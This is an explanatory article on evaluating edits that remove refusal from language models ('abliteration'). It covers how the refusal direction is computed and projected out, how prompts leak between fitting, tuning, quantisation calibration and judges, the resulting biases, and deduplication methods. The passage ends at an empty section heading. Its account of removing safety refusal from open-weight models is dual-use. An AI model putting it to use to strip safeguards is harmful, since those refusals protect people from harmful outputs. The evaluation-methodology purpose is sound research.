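# Held-out prompts and calibration data when measuring whether a model edit removed a behaviour

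## What a behaviour edit is and which data it uses

A large language model turns a prompt into a reply through many layers of arithmetic. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers used in that arithmetic, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as the parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. Activations are the intermediate results the model computes for a particular prompt, so they change from prompt to prompt while the weights stay the same. Some developers publish their model's weights for download. Anyone can then run and alter this "open-weight" model, and the developer cannot recall it.

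An edit is a targeted change to a trained model's weights or activations, made to add, change or remove a behaviour. Some edits correct a single fact, while others remove refusal. Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, mostly ones that could lead to harm, but refusal depends on the weights, so anyone who has them can try to change it. Practitioners call removing refusal "abliteration", and public model sites host many models edited this way.

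To test an edited model, researchers give it a set of requests that the original would refuse. The share it still refuses is the residual refusal, so 30 refusals on 300 prompts is 10%. Making the edit also uses prompts, and if the test reuses them or includes very similar ones, the measured residual refusal can be too low.

### The refusal direction

The method that much later work builds on comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran chat models on harmful requests and on harmless ones, recorded the activations at the same point inside the model, and subtracted one average from the other:

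*r* = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

This *r* is the refusal direction. A real activation is a list of thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the activations average (5, 2) on harmful prompts and (1, 2) on harmless ones. Then *r* is the difference, (4, 0). Removing the component along *r* means setting the first number to zero for every prompt and leaving the second unchanged.

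Arditi and colleagues removed this component in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and the models refused far fewer harmful requests. Adding *r* had the opposite effect. One model, for example, refused to list the benefits of yoga. Removing the component from the activations each time the model runs gives the same result as editing the weights once to remove it.

The formula picks up any average difference between the two sets of prompts, not refusal specifically. That includes harm, but also topic, length and phrasing if those differ too. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026), a review of the field, reports that Petrov found no working refusal direction when using harmless prompts that matched the harmful ones in topic. The edit therefore depends substantially on the fitting prompts, which are the prompts used to compute it.

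The formula gives a different *r* at each point inside the model, so Arditi and colleagues had a set of candidates. They tried these on a "validation" set and kept the one that lowered refusal most while changing little on harmless prompts. Prompts used this way, to choose among candidate edits or settings, are tuning prompts. Final test prompts play no part in fitting or tuning, and the evaluator scores them only after choosing the edit. Young, who compared removal methods on older and newer models, used larger sets of prompts for the same three roles.

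| Role | Arditi and colleagues | Young |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting prompts | 128 harmful, from AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and TDC2023; 128 harmless, from Alpaca | 400 harmful and 400 harmless, from the training parts of two public datasets |
| Tuning prompts | 32 harmful, from HarmBench's validation set; 32 harmless, from Alpaca | 100 harmful and 100 harmless, from the test parts of the same two datasets |
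| Final test prompts | 100 harmful, from JailbreakBench; 159 harmful, from HarmBench's test set; 100 harmless, from Alpaca | 972 harmful and 350 harmless, from four public benchmarks and a bank of malicious-code requests |

Young's tuning prompts are labelled "test" in their source dataset, but they are not held out, because the search for the best edit used them.

Arditi and colleagues filtered their sets of harmful instructions so that no instruction appears in more than one set. This prevents the most obvious form of leakage. Leakage is any route by which information from the final test reaches the fitting, choosing, calibration or scoring of the edit. They also describe a filter that drops harmful prompts the unedited model was unlikely to refuse. This filter depends only on the original model's behaviour, so it doesn't give the edit an unfair advantage, but it limits the result to requests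 where there was a refusal to remove.

The tuning prompts and 159 of the test prompts came from HarmBench, so they form a same-source split, meaning that the prompts differ but come from one dataset and share its topics and phrasing. The JailbreakBench test prompts are only partly independent of the data used for fitting and tuning. *JailbreakBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports that 18% of its requests come from AdvBench and 27% from TDC and HarmBench, all of which Arditi and colleagues had used for fitting or tuning. The other 55% are original. The design is still careful, and it supports a claim about the blunt harmful requests that fill these public benchmarks. It provides weaker evidence about other kinds of requests.

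### One direction or several

The "single direction" of the title has drawn objections. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging, and found several independent ones, along with cones of directions that all control refusal. The results of Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, were closer to the original claim. In the two models they tested, one direction was enough to induce or suppress refusals that stem from safety training, although several different directions did this about equally well. Even five directions together did not reliably control refusal in other contexts, such as when an instruction tells the model to turn down every request.

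These results conflict less than they seem to, because the fact that many directions work does not show that an edit has to remove many. The practical difficulty is that "refusal" covers several behaviours. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of prompts, including incomplete questions and requests beyond the model's abilities. Adding any of these directions had nearly the same effect. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still refused at rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on the types unrelated to safety. An evaluator who tested only safety prompts would have missed the remaining refusals.

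Models differ as well. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) finds that the single-direction picture holds strongly in a Llama and a Gemma model but only moderately in a Qwen model. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, traced refusal in one OLMo model to a narrow signal of harm, whereas in a Llama model it drew on broader moral content. In reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, the effect of an edit can also depend on whether the chain of thought is rewritten. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, pushed one such model's activations away from refusal. This reversed 39% of refusals when the original chain of thought stayed in place and 94% when the model wrote a new one under the same push.

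Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, and that training a model to accept harmful instructions barely changed how it represented harmfulness. A low refusal rate after an edit therefore does not show that the model has stopped recognising harm.

### One prompt collection, five uses

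The same set of prompts can be used at every stage of this work, sometimes under another name. One example is AdvBench, a public collection of 520 harmful instructions.

The prompts used for fitting shape the edit directly. Arditi and colleagues took some of their 128 harmful fitting prompts from AdvBench, and each contributed 1/128 of the harmful average, so its topic and wording went into *r* along with its harmfulness. Edits with more adjustable parameters can follow their fitting prompts even more closely, and Young warns that one such method may overfit them. Scoring an edit on its fitting prompts therefore partly measures how well it fits the data used to make it.

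Suppose a researcher sets some AdvBench prompts aside for tuning, leaving them out of the average but using them to choose among candidate edits. Young's search ran 100 trials for each model and method. Among the trials that stayed within a limit on side effects, it kept the one with the fewest refusals on the tuning prompts. A candidate chosen this way is usually good but also somewhat lucky on those particular prompts, so its tuning score overstates how well it removes refusals.

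The final test should use prompts that played no part in fitting or tuning the edit, but some overlap often remains. For example, 18% of JailbreakBench comes from AdvBench, so a researcher who fits on AdvBench and tests on JailbreakBench is using partly the same material for both. Young fixed the list of 972 harmful test prompts before generating any responses to them, yet 44 matched a prompt in the dataset that had supplied the fitting and tuning prompts, 36 of them exactly. Young flagged these and reported results with and without them. Researchers also turn test prompts into tuning prompts if they adjust the edit after seeing the final scores and then run the test again, even if the write-up still calls the prompts held-out.

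Many people run a smaller, quantised copy of the model that the evaluator tested. Quantisation means storing a model's numbers in fewer bits, for example 8 or 4 instead of 16. The full-precision model is the unquantised one, here usually in a 16-bit format called bf16. Quantisation often uses a calibration corpus, which is text run through the model to decide which rounding errors matter most. Test prompts can also end up in this corpus. One of the datasets that *Q-resafe* (2025) uses to assist quantisation is derived from AdvBench. If the final test also draws on AdvBench, the rounding may have preserved the model's behaviour on those requests better than on others, which would make the quantised copy's score look closer to the full-precision score than it should.

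*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), which studies compressing the activations a model keeps from earlier text, reverses the roles. It uses its own benchmark of refusal and jailbreak prompts for calibration as well as testing, and all 520 AdvBench prompts as an outside check. Because the same dataset can be calibration data in one project and a fair test in another, readers can't judge leakage from its name alone.

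The last step uses a judge, a rule or model that labels each response as a refusal or not. Many judges are trained models with their own training data. *WildGuard* (2024) describes a widely used judge trained on 86,759 items from synthetic prompts, real conversations and existing annotated datasets. If test prompts are in a judge's training set, the judge may label replies to them more accurately than replies to new requests, which would make its measured accuracy too high. A judge can also mislabel unfamiliar replies. Young used WildGuard for the final test and notes that nobody has validated it against human labels on the outputs of edited models.

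A simple rule, such as a list of stock phrases like "I'm sorry", needs no training data but can miss many refusals. When Yang and colleagues compared one such list with human labels on 50 responses from their reasoning model, it caught only 36% of the refusals. Missed refusals make removal look more complete than it is. If the same list was used to tune the edit, the search may have selected an edit that leaves the model refusing in words that aren't on the list.

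### Three claims that a score can support

Someone who reports low residual refusal may mean that the edit works on the tested prompts, on similar prompts, or in general. Each claim needs different evidence, and researchers can easily test only the first but write as if they had shown the third.

Research on editing facts has separate names for the two narrower claims. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls success on the prompt used for the edit "reliability" and success on paraphrases of it "generalization". In one example, the edit teaches a model to whom the photographer Grete Stern was married, and the paraphrase asks who her spouse was. Under the field's usual scoring, average success on the CounterFact benchmark was 96.5% on the edit's own prompts and 40.5% on paraphrases. On the ZsRE benchmark, it was 95.6% and 79.2%. Realistic testing cut success on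 everyday questions to 38.5%, but the paper attributes most of that drop to a separate problem with the usual scoring, which fed the model parts of the correct answer during the test. Removing refusal is a different task from inserting a fact, so these percentages do not apply to it, but the distinction between reliability and generalization does.

For refusal, scores on the prompts used for fitting or tuning can support a claim only about those prompts. Scores on held-out prompts from the same source support a claim about similar prompts, provided the evaluator has removed duplicates and near-duplicates. A claim about refusal in general needs prompts from other sources, with other topics and phrasing, and prompts that test other kinds of refusal if the claim is to cover them. Even these prompts support the general claim only to a degree, because a finite test set can't cover every request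 people might make.

The measured effect of an edit can also depend on the conditions of use. Arditi and colleagues edited Llama-2 7B and Qwen 7B by the same method and tested both on the same 159 HarmBench requests, with and without a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's message). A classifier judged that the edited Llama model carried out 79.9% of the requests without a system prompt, but only 22.6% with its default one. For the edited Qwen model, the figures were 74.8% without a system prompt and 79.2% with one. A general claim about the edited Llama model based only on the run without a system prompt would have been badly wrong. Quantisation also changes the conditions of use, and a score measured at full precision doesn't show its effect.

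## Why reused prompts overstate removal

Reused prompts can overstate removal in two ways. Fitting bias occurs when an edit is tested on the prompts it was fitted to, because the edit partly follows accidental features of those prompts. Selection bias occurs when the tuning prompts used to choose among candidate edits are also used to report the result, because the candidate with the best score tends to have been lucky on those prompts. The two biases have different formulas, and an edit with almost no fitting bias can still have a large selection bias.

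### Fitting bias

Take the refusal direction again. For one harmful prompt, subtract the harmless average from the prompt's activations and call the result *d*. Part of *d* is what harmful prompts have in common on average, *r*. The rest is noise, *e*, which comes from that prompt's own topic, length and wording:

*d* = *r* + *e*

Here *r* is the direction that an unlimited supply of prompts would give. A researcher has only *n* harmful fitting prompts, and averaging them gives an estimate, written *r̂*:

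*r̂* = *r* + (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₙ) / *n*

The noise terms partly cancel, but some noise remains, and it belongs to the particular prompts that went into the average.

To see how strongly the edit acts on a prompt, take the dot product of *d* and *r̂*: multiply the two lists of numbers entry by entry and add up the products. For a new prompt, the noise in *d* has nothing to do with the noise in *r̂*, so every term that contains noise averages out to zero. That leaves *r* multiplied by itself, which is ‖*r*‖², the squared length of *r*. For a fitting prompt, one more term survives. The prompt's own noise is inside *r̂* with weight 1/*n*, and noise multiplied by itself can't be negative, so it doesn't average out. Its expected size is tr(Σ)/*n*, where tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances of all the numbers in the activation, or equivalently the average squared length of *e*. So the expected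 dot products are:

- fitting prompt: ‖*r*‖² + tr(Σ)/*n*
- new prompt: ‖*r*‖²

Suppose that ‖*r*‖² = 100 and tr(Σ) = 400. The direction then has length 10, and a typical prompt's noise has length 20. With 32 fitting prompts, the expected dot product is 100 + 400/32 = 112.5 for a fitting prompt and 100 for a new one. With 400 fitting prompts, it is 101 for a fitting prompt and still 100 for a new one.

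The same noise makes removal look more complete than it is. Subtracting the component along *r̂* brings the average difference between harmful and harmless fitting prompts to exactly zero, however few there are, because that difference is *r̂*. On new prompts the average difference is *r*, and since *r̂* points slightly away from *r*, the edit leaves part of *r* behind. If the noise spreads over many entries of the activation, a length of about 3.3 out of the original 10 remains with 32 fitting prompts.

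| Harmful fitting prompts | Dot product, fitting prompt | Dot product, new prompt | Average difference left on fitting prompts | Average difference left on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 112.5 | 100 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 128 | 103.1 | 100 | 0 | 1.7 |
| 400 | 101 | 100 | 0 | 1.0 |

These numbers measure activations and don't convert directly into refusal rates, because a small leftover difference may or may not be enough to make the model refuse. A 12.5% excess in the dot product doesn't mean that the refusal rate is 12.5 points too low.

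The bias shrinks as *n* grows because each prompt contributes only 1/*n* of the average, so less of its noise ends up in *r̂*. The derivation treats the harmless average as exact, but errors in that average raise both dot products equally, so the gap between them doesn't change. The derivation also makes a stronger assumption, that the prompts are independent draws from one population. Any topic or style they share stays in *r̂* no matter how many prompts the researcher adds, and a same-source split can't reveal it. An exact duplicate of a fitting prompt has the same noise as the original, so it behaves like a fitting prompt even if it is in the test set.

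An average fits little noise because no single prompt can move it far, but an edit with many free parameters can fit much more. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009), a paper on the misuse of brain-imaging data, explains the two extremes. Even a plain mean fits some noise, so measurements spread a little less around their own mean than around the true one, and statisticians correct the variance by dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*. At the other extreme, a flat boundary in 100 dimensions can perfectly separate almost any 100 points into two groups, even if both groups come from the same distribution.

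Ordinary regression lies between these extremes. Fitting *p* adjustable numbers to *n* noisy measurements absorbs, on average, a share *p*/*n* of the noise variance. With 400 measurements, fitting one adjustable number absorbs 0.25% of the variance, and fitting 100 absorbs 25%. By rough analogy, an edit flexible enough to absorb a quarter of each fitting prompt's noise would turn the 101 in the example into 200.

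Activations contain thousands of numbers, so some boundary would almost certainly separate 400 harmful prompts from 400 harmless ones perfectly, even with randomly shuffled labels. An edit that optimises thousands of weights until the model processes harmful prompts like harmless ones can overfit in a similar way, unless other constraints prevent it. Its success on the prompts used to fit it is therefore very weak evidence that it will work on others.

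### Selection bias

Suppose a search produces 100 candidate edits, each with a true refusal rate of 20%. The researcher scores every candidate on the same 100 tuning prompts and keeps the one with the fewest refusals.

A single score will rarely be exactly 20%. If the 100 prompts are a random sample, its standard deviation is

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points.

Assume for the moment that the candidates' errors are independent and follow a bell curve. The lowest of 100 such scores lies on average 2.51 standard deviations below the true value:

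20 − 2.51 × 4 ≈ 10%

The researcher would report 10% residual refusal for an edit that leaves 20%. (The bell curve is slightly off because refusals come in whole numbers, and an exact calculation gives 10.6%.) Picking the lowest of the 100 scores biases the estimate downward, even though each score is unbiased on its own.

Independence is unrealistic, because all the candidates face the same prompts. If the tuning set happens to contain many requests that are easy to stop refusing, every candidate benefits. That shared luck moves all the scores up or down together and doesn't help any candidate win. Only the luck that differs between candidates affects the choice. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, a quarter of their variance is of this kind, and its standard deviation is 4 × √(1 − 0.75) = 2 points:

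20 − 2.51 × 2 ≈ 15%

In this example, a correlation of 0.75 means that any two candidates give different outcomes on about 8 of the 100 prompts, compared with 32 if their errors were independent. A researcher who keeps the response to each tuning prompt can count these disagreements to see roughly which case is closer to their own.

Some evidence suggests that correlations will be high. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, found that image classifiers agree in their predictions far more than their accuracy alone would imply, and that models from one large search over settings are also very similar. They proved that this similarity limits how much researchers overfit a test set by reusing it. But they didn't study edits, and the 0.75 here is only an illustration.

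For other cases, write *p* for the true refusal rate, *m* for the number of tuning prompts and *ρ* for the correlation. Then

expected best score ≈ *p* − *c* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*m*) × √(1 − *ρ*)

where *c* depends on the number of candidates. It rises quickly at first and then slowly. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives about 0.85 for 3 candidates and about 2 for 30, so going from 3 candidates to 100 only triples the bias. More tuning prompts help too. Using 400 instead of 100 halves the bias, and the best score becomes about 15% with independent errors and 17.5% with correlated ones. With 32 prompts, the standard deviation of a single score grows from 4 points to 7.

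The least realistic assumption is that all 100 candidates are equally good. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) analysed the same problem for business decisions, where the option with the highest estimated value tends to fall short of its estimate. In a correction to that paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed that the expected shortfall shrinks as the true values of the options move apart. A candidate that is far better than the rest will be selected even without a lucky score.

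A real search is somewhere in between. Young drew the first 30 of each search's 100 trials at random, and many random trials probably have no chance of producing the best score. If only 10 equally good candidates could win, *c* is about 1.54, and the best score is about 14% with independent errors and 17% with correlated ones. But a search that uses early results to guide later trials will also return to settings that did well by luck, so it can end up with many closely matched candidates.

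*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes a well-known case of this in language model evaluation. On Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chat models based on users' votes, a company could test several variants privately and publish only the best. In a simulated family of variants with an average underlying score of 1,200, testing 20 of them raised the highest score found by about 50 points.

Scoring the chosen edit once on new prompts removes both biases. The new prompts were not used to compute *r̂* or choose the edit, so if they are of the same kind as the tuning prompts, the expected score in the example is 20% whether the search tried 3 candidates or 3,000. In practice, a gap between tuning and final test scores can also come from harder test prompts or a different judge.

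### The same errors in older fields

Holding out prompts doesn't help if the researcher does it after choosing the edit. Suppose a researcher chooses an edit using all 500 available prompts, then sets 100 aside as a test set. Those 100 prompts have already influenced the edit.

Cancer researchers made this mistake around 2000 when classifying tissue samples by the activity of a few genes, chosen from thousands, with fewer than a hundred samples. Many used cross-validation, which splits the data into parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the others. But they had already selected the genes using all the samples. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, repeated the gene selection inside each round, using only that round's training samples. On a set of 62 colon samples, the faulty method gave an error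 of 6.5% for a rule with three genes, while the corrected estimate for rules of this kind was about 15%.

In a further test, the labels were shuffled so that the genes contained no information about which samples were tumours. The faulty method still gave an average error close to zero for a rule with 128 genes. The corrected error estimates were between 40% and 45%, about the same as guessing.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues obtained a similar result with brain scans. Volunteers looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the scans to pick out the locations in one brain region that responded differently between conditions, before dividing the scans into training and test halves. A simple classifier then appeared to identify both the kind of object and the volunteer's task from the test scans with more than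 90% accuracy. It did equally well when the researchers replaced the scans with random numbers. When they chose the locations without using the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy fell to about 75% for the kind of object, which was clearly above chance, and to chance for the task. The first analysis had therefore exaggerated a real effect and produced a false one, and the two could not be distinguished by their scores.

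In the same paper, Kriegeskorte and colleagues surveyed 134 brain-imaging studies published in five leading journals in 2008 and found at least one circular analysis in 42% of them. They didn't conclude that all those studies were wrong, since the distortion may be small and the main claim may not depend on it. Likewise, reused prompts are a reason to distrust the reported removal figure, but they don't show that the edit failed.

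*Very Important Pool (VIP) genes*, a later paper on gene selection, calls reporting a tuning score a less severe error than selecting genes on all the data, because the candidates come from the training samples alone and the validation samples are used only to choose among them. That ranking makes sense when a method can search thousands of genes for patterns in a few dozen samples. It may not hold for a refusal direction averaged over 400 prompts, where fitting adds little bias and choosing among 100 candidates can add a lot.

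Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, show how common such errors remain. They collected 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields, in which reviewers had found leakage affecting a total of 294 papers. They consider this a lower bound, partly because most of the reviewers read only the papers and didn't check the code. They also re-examined studies of civil war prediction in which complex models had seemed far better than decades-old statistical methods, and found that the advantage disappeared once they corrected the leakage.

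Their eight types of leakage fall into three groups, all of which have counterparts in the testing of edits:

| Group in Kapoor and Narayanan | Counterpart when testing an edit |
|---|---|
| Training and test data not cleanly separate | Scoring an edit on its fitting prompts; choosing it with the test prompts; leaving duplicates in both sets |
| The model uses information it should not have | A judge that sees which replies come from the edited model |
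| Test data differ from the cases the claim is about | Testing on blunt requests from one dataset and claiming removal in general |

Both biases derived above belong to the first row. Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that researchers make these errors more easily than entrants in a prediction contest, because a contest's organisers withhold the test data until the end, whereas a researcher usually has the whole dataset from the start.

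### Is a one-direction edit too simple to overfit?

A defender of one-direction edits could object that all this applies only to complicated models, because the direction is just the difference between two averages and nobody adjusted its thousands of numbers individually to lower the refusal score.

This objection is largely right about fitting bias. With 400 fitting prompts, the example gave 101 against 100, a difference too small to worry about. The objection is weaker with 32 prompts, but an average still follows its data far less closely than an edit with thousands of free parameters.

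Selection bias depends on the number of candidates, the number of tuning prompts, the true refusal rate and the correlation between errors, but not on how complicated each edit is. If those quantities are equal, picking the best of a hundred simple edits produces the same bias as picking the best of a hundred complicated ones. One-direction edits also go through this kind of selection. Arditi and colleagues chose theirs from a set of candidates, and Young put even the simplest one-direction edit through the full 100-trial search.

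Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, tested a classifier with only two settings to tune. They compared choosing the settings once on all the data with choosing them afresh inside each round of cross-validation. Choosing them once made the error look lower on all 13 benchmarks, and on 11 of these the difference was more than twice its standard error. The largest gap, on a breast cancer dataset, was only 1.2 percentage points (26.3% instead of 27.5%), but on many of the benchmarks the gap was about as large as the typical difference between competing classifiers.

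Simplicity can still help indirectly. An edit with few settings to tune tends to produce similar candidates whose errors correlate strongly, so choosing the one with the best score selects less for luck. Cawley and Talbot also tried a version of their classifier with a separate setting for every input. On a heart disease dataset with 13 inputs, this version did better than the simpler one on the measure used for tuning, but its error on test data was 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the simpler one. Too much tuning had made the classifier worse and its score misleading. For a simple edit, the 15% in the worked example is therefore a more plausible result than the 10%, but the true figure is still 20%.

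The bias also does not cancel out when a researcher compares two edits by their tuning scores. Cawley and Talbot found that three classifiers performed about equally under a sound procedure, but one appeared significantly better than the other two when it alone was evaluated by a biased procedure then in common use. When all three were evaluated by the biased procedure, some still gained more than others, and further tests showed that the least reliable way of choosing settings gained the most. Ranking edits by tuning score can therefore favour the edit whose search overfitted the tuning prompts most.

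## Dividing the prompts and finding overlaps

Scoring the chosen edit on new prompts removes both fitting bias and selection bias, provided that the prompts really are new to the edit. Collections of harmful prompts often borrow from one another, so the evaluator has to check. The steps go in this order:

1. Fix the final test set before running any edited model.
2. Give every other prompt one role, either fitting or tuning.
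3. Normalise the text and remove exact matches between roles.
4. Search for near-duplicates, by string and by meaning.
5. Report the final result with and without the prompts that the search flagged.

### Fixing the test set and assigning roles

An evaluator who chooses test prompts after reading an edited model's replies may drop prompts that seem ambiguous and drew refusals. Fixing the list first prevents this. It helps to record the version of each source dataset, the random seed used to draw from it, and a hash of the finished file (a short code that changes if any character in the file changes). Young stored versions and hashes for the test prompts but did not pin the versions of the datasets that supplied the fitting and tuning prompts. If those datasets change online, the overlap check will be harder to repeat.

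Giving each prompt one role is harder when an edit has several stages. In *REACT*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built an edit that makes reasoning models safer by adding a direction to the activations once, near the start of the chain of thought. They had 170 prompts, each with a safe and an unsafe continuation. They used all 170 to compute the average that gave the starting direction, and then used 32 of them in a further optimisation. They drew on the other 138 to set the edit's strength in two of their three models. Because those prompts had already shaped the direction through the average, the researchers do not call them fully held out. A table with a row for each prompt and a column for each stage makes this kind of reuse easy to see.

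Prompts that contain the same underlying request also need to stay in the same set. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested 150 small models to see whether models trained separately on the same data are vulnerable to the same jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past refusal. Their material included 1,212 jailbreak prompts from HarmBench, each of which puts one of 300 harmful requests into one of 91 reusable templates, so each request appears about four times on average.

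Suppose a researcher splits these prompts at random, with 80% for fitting and 20% for the final test. If a test prompt's request appears in four templates, the chance that the other three versions are all in the test set too is about 0.2³, or 0.8%. For roughly 99% of such test prompts, the fitting set would therefore contain the same request in another template.

If the researcher splits the requests first and puts each prompt on the same side as its request, no request appears on both sides, but the templates still overlap. Splitting both requests and templates 80 to 20 removes that overlap, but the researcher must then discard the roughly 32% of prompts whose request and template fall on different sides. About 64% of the 1,212 prompts would remain for fitting and 4%, only about 48 prompts, for testing. Splitting both evenly would leave about 300 prompts on each side.

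### Exact matches and near-duplicates

Zhang and colleagues first normalised the prompts to remove differences that don't affect meaning. They ignored capitalisation, collapsed repeated spaces and applied a Unicode standard that converts variants of a character, such as full-width letters, to one form. They then compared five sets of prompts: 170 used to find the direction, 900 used to train a classifier that decides when to apply the edit, and three test sets. No prompt from either training set appeared in a test set. The two training sets shared 88 prompts, so the direction and the classifier do not come from independent data, but this doesn't affect the final test. The two harmful test sets shared 2 prompts, and pooling the results would count these twice.

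Exact matching misses prompts that differ by even one word, so Young also flagged two prompts as near-duplicates if they scored at least 0.6 on Jaccard similarity and at least 0.8 on SequenceMatcher. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words the prompts share divided by the number that appear in either. SequenceMatcher, a standard Python tool, also takes order into account.

The prompts "Write a short guide to baking bread at home" and "Write a short guide to baking rye bread at home" share 9 of their 10 distinct words, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.9. SequenceMatcher, applied to the characters, gives about 0.96, and the rule flags the pair. "Explain how someone could make a loaf in their own kitchen" asks for nearly the same thing as the first prompt, but the two share only the word "a" out of 19 distinct words. Their Jaccard similarity is about 0.05, so the rule misses this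 pair.

Another common string check looks for shared runs of eight consecutive words or word pieces, called 8-grams. Chang and colleagues used one to drop benchmark prompts that also appeared in their models' safety training data, which left 6,226 prompts. An 8-gram search can find a request inside a long jailbreak template, where the many added words would make the Jaccard similarity low. It is weaker on short prompts. For example, the two bread prompts share no run of eight words because "rye" breaks up the wording they have in common.

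A search by meaning can catch paraphrases. An embedding model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the usual way to compare two lists *a* and *b* is their cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The cosine similarity of two prompts' embeddings is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. No single cut-off works for every collection, because two different requests about one topic can score as high as two wordings of the same request. With 972 test prompts and 500 fitting and tuning prompts, there are 486,000 pairs, which is too many to read, but a person can read the closest match for each test prompt, starting with the most similar pairs. The reader marks a pair as a duplicate if both prompts make the same request. If they only share a topic, the reader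 notes that instead, because such pairs limit how widely the test result applies.

Young's check compares only wording, and Zhang and colleagues state that theirs does not rule out near-duplicates. Their count of zero is therefore good evidence against copied prompts but weak evidence against paraphrased ones.

If the evaluator finds a match before the edit exists, the simplest remedy is to delete the prompt from the fitting or tuning set, which leaves the test set intact. After the edit, deleting it there no longer helps because the prompt has already influenced the edit, so the evaluator can only drop or flag it in the test set. Flagging is better because readers can then see how much the overlap mattered. The evaluator should also search any calibration corpus for matches if they plan to test a quantised copy.

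Test prompts can also overlap with the original model's training data, a separate problem that Chang and colleagues addressed by removing the overlap. A developer may have trained a model to refuse the prompts in a public benchmark, or paraphrases of them. Young notes that all four public benchmarks in the test set came out before the oldest model in the study, so any of the models could have been trained on them. Such training could make refusal on those prompts harder to remove and raise the score, whereas overlap with the fitting or tuning prompts tends to lower it. Comparing the test prompts with only the fitting and tuning prompts can't detect overlap with the training data.

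### Different names, same prompts

Young took the fitting and tuning prompts from a dataset called "harmful_behaviors" and the harmful test prompts from five sources with other names. The fitting dataset is a repackaged version of AdvBench, however, and some of the test sources contain AdvBench prompts too. Besides JailbreakBench and HarmBench, the test sources were StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 harmful requests; XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts designed to reveal exaggerated refusal; and Young's own bank of malicious-code requests. The search for matches gave these counts:

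| Source of harmful test prompts | Prompts | Exact matches | Near-duplicates | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 11 | 6 | 17 | 17.0% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 25 | 1 | 26 | 8.3% |
| HarmBench | 159 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6% |
| XSTest | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Malicious-code bank | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 972 | 36 | 8 | 44 | 4.5% |

The 17 matches in JailbreakBench are close to the 18% of its requests that its creators attribute to AdvBench. Exact matching would have found only 11 of them, probably because some prompts changed slightly between collections. The malicious-code bank has no matches partly because Young excluded items from the fitting dataset and JailbreakBench before drawing the sample. The bank's 200 test items come from six earlier sets.

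The total of 44 may slightly overstate the leakage. Young compared the test prompts with all 520 prompts in the fitting dataset, but the search for edits used only 500, so a few matches may involve prompts that did not influence any edit. But paraphrases that the string rule missed would add to the total.

### How far the overlap could move the score

Let *f* be the flagged share of the test set. The residual refusal on the full set is a weighted average:

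*R*(all) = (1 − *f*) × *R*(unflagged) + *f* × *R*(flagged)

The flagged prompts can contribute anything from 0 to *f* to the score. In the worst case, the edited model would have refused every flagged prompt if they had been new, but refuses none because of the overlap. The score is then too low by *f*, which is 44/972, or 4.5 percentage points, for Young's full test set. It is 17 points for JailbreakBench alone and 8.3 for StrongREJECT alone.

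The real distortion is probably much smaller than the worst case. Suppose an edited model refuses 93 of the 928 unflagged prompts and none of the 44 flagged ones. Its residual refusal rate is 9.6% on the full set and 10.0% on the unflagged prompts. If the model would otherwise have refused flagged prompts at the same rate as the rest, the overlap lowered the score by less than half a percentage point. In the worst case, it would have refused all 44 flagged prompts without the overlap, and the true figure is 137/972, or 14.1%. On JailbreakBench, with the same 10% rate, the likely distortion is 1.7 points and the worst case is 17 points.

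Whether leakage matters depends on the claim. An edit that appears to cut refusal from 90% to 10% has clearly removed most of it, even if the true figure is 14%. But the same four-point error could be larger than the result itself if the claim is that refusal fell to 2%, or that one edit beats another by three points. In Young's study, two differences between older and newer models, both under five points, stopped being statistically significant without the 44 prompts. This doesn't prove that leakage caused the differences, because both had only just reached significance and a smaller test set makes any difference harder to establish.

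The worst case covers only the prompts the search flagged. If a search by meaning found 50 more, *f* would rise to 94/972 and the limit to 9.7 points.

Reporting results on the flagged prompts separately, with the original model's refusal rate on them, is also useful. If the edited model refuses the flagged prompts less often than the others, that suggests leakage, but the edit may also remove refusals more easily on prompts copied from AdvBench. With only 44 flagged prompts, the comparison will usually be too imprecise to tell these explanations apart.

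### How new the test prompts are

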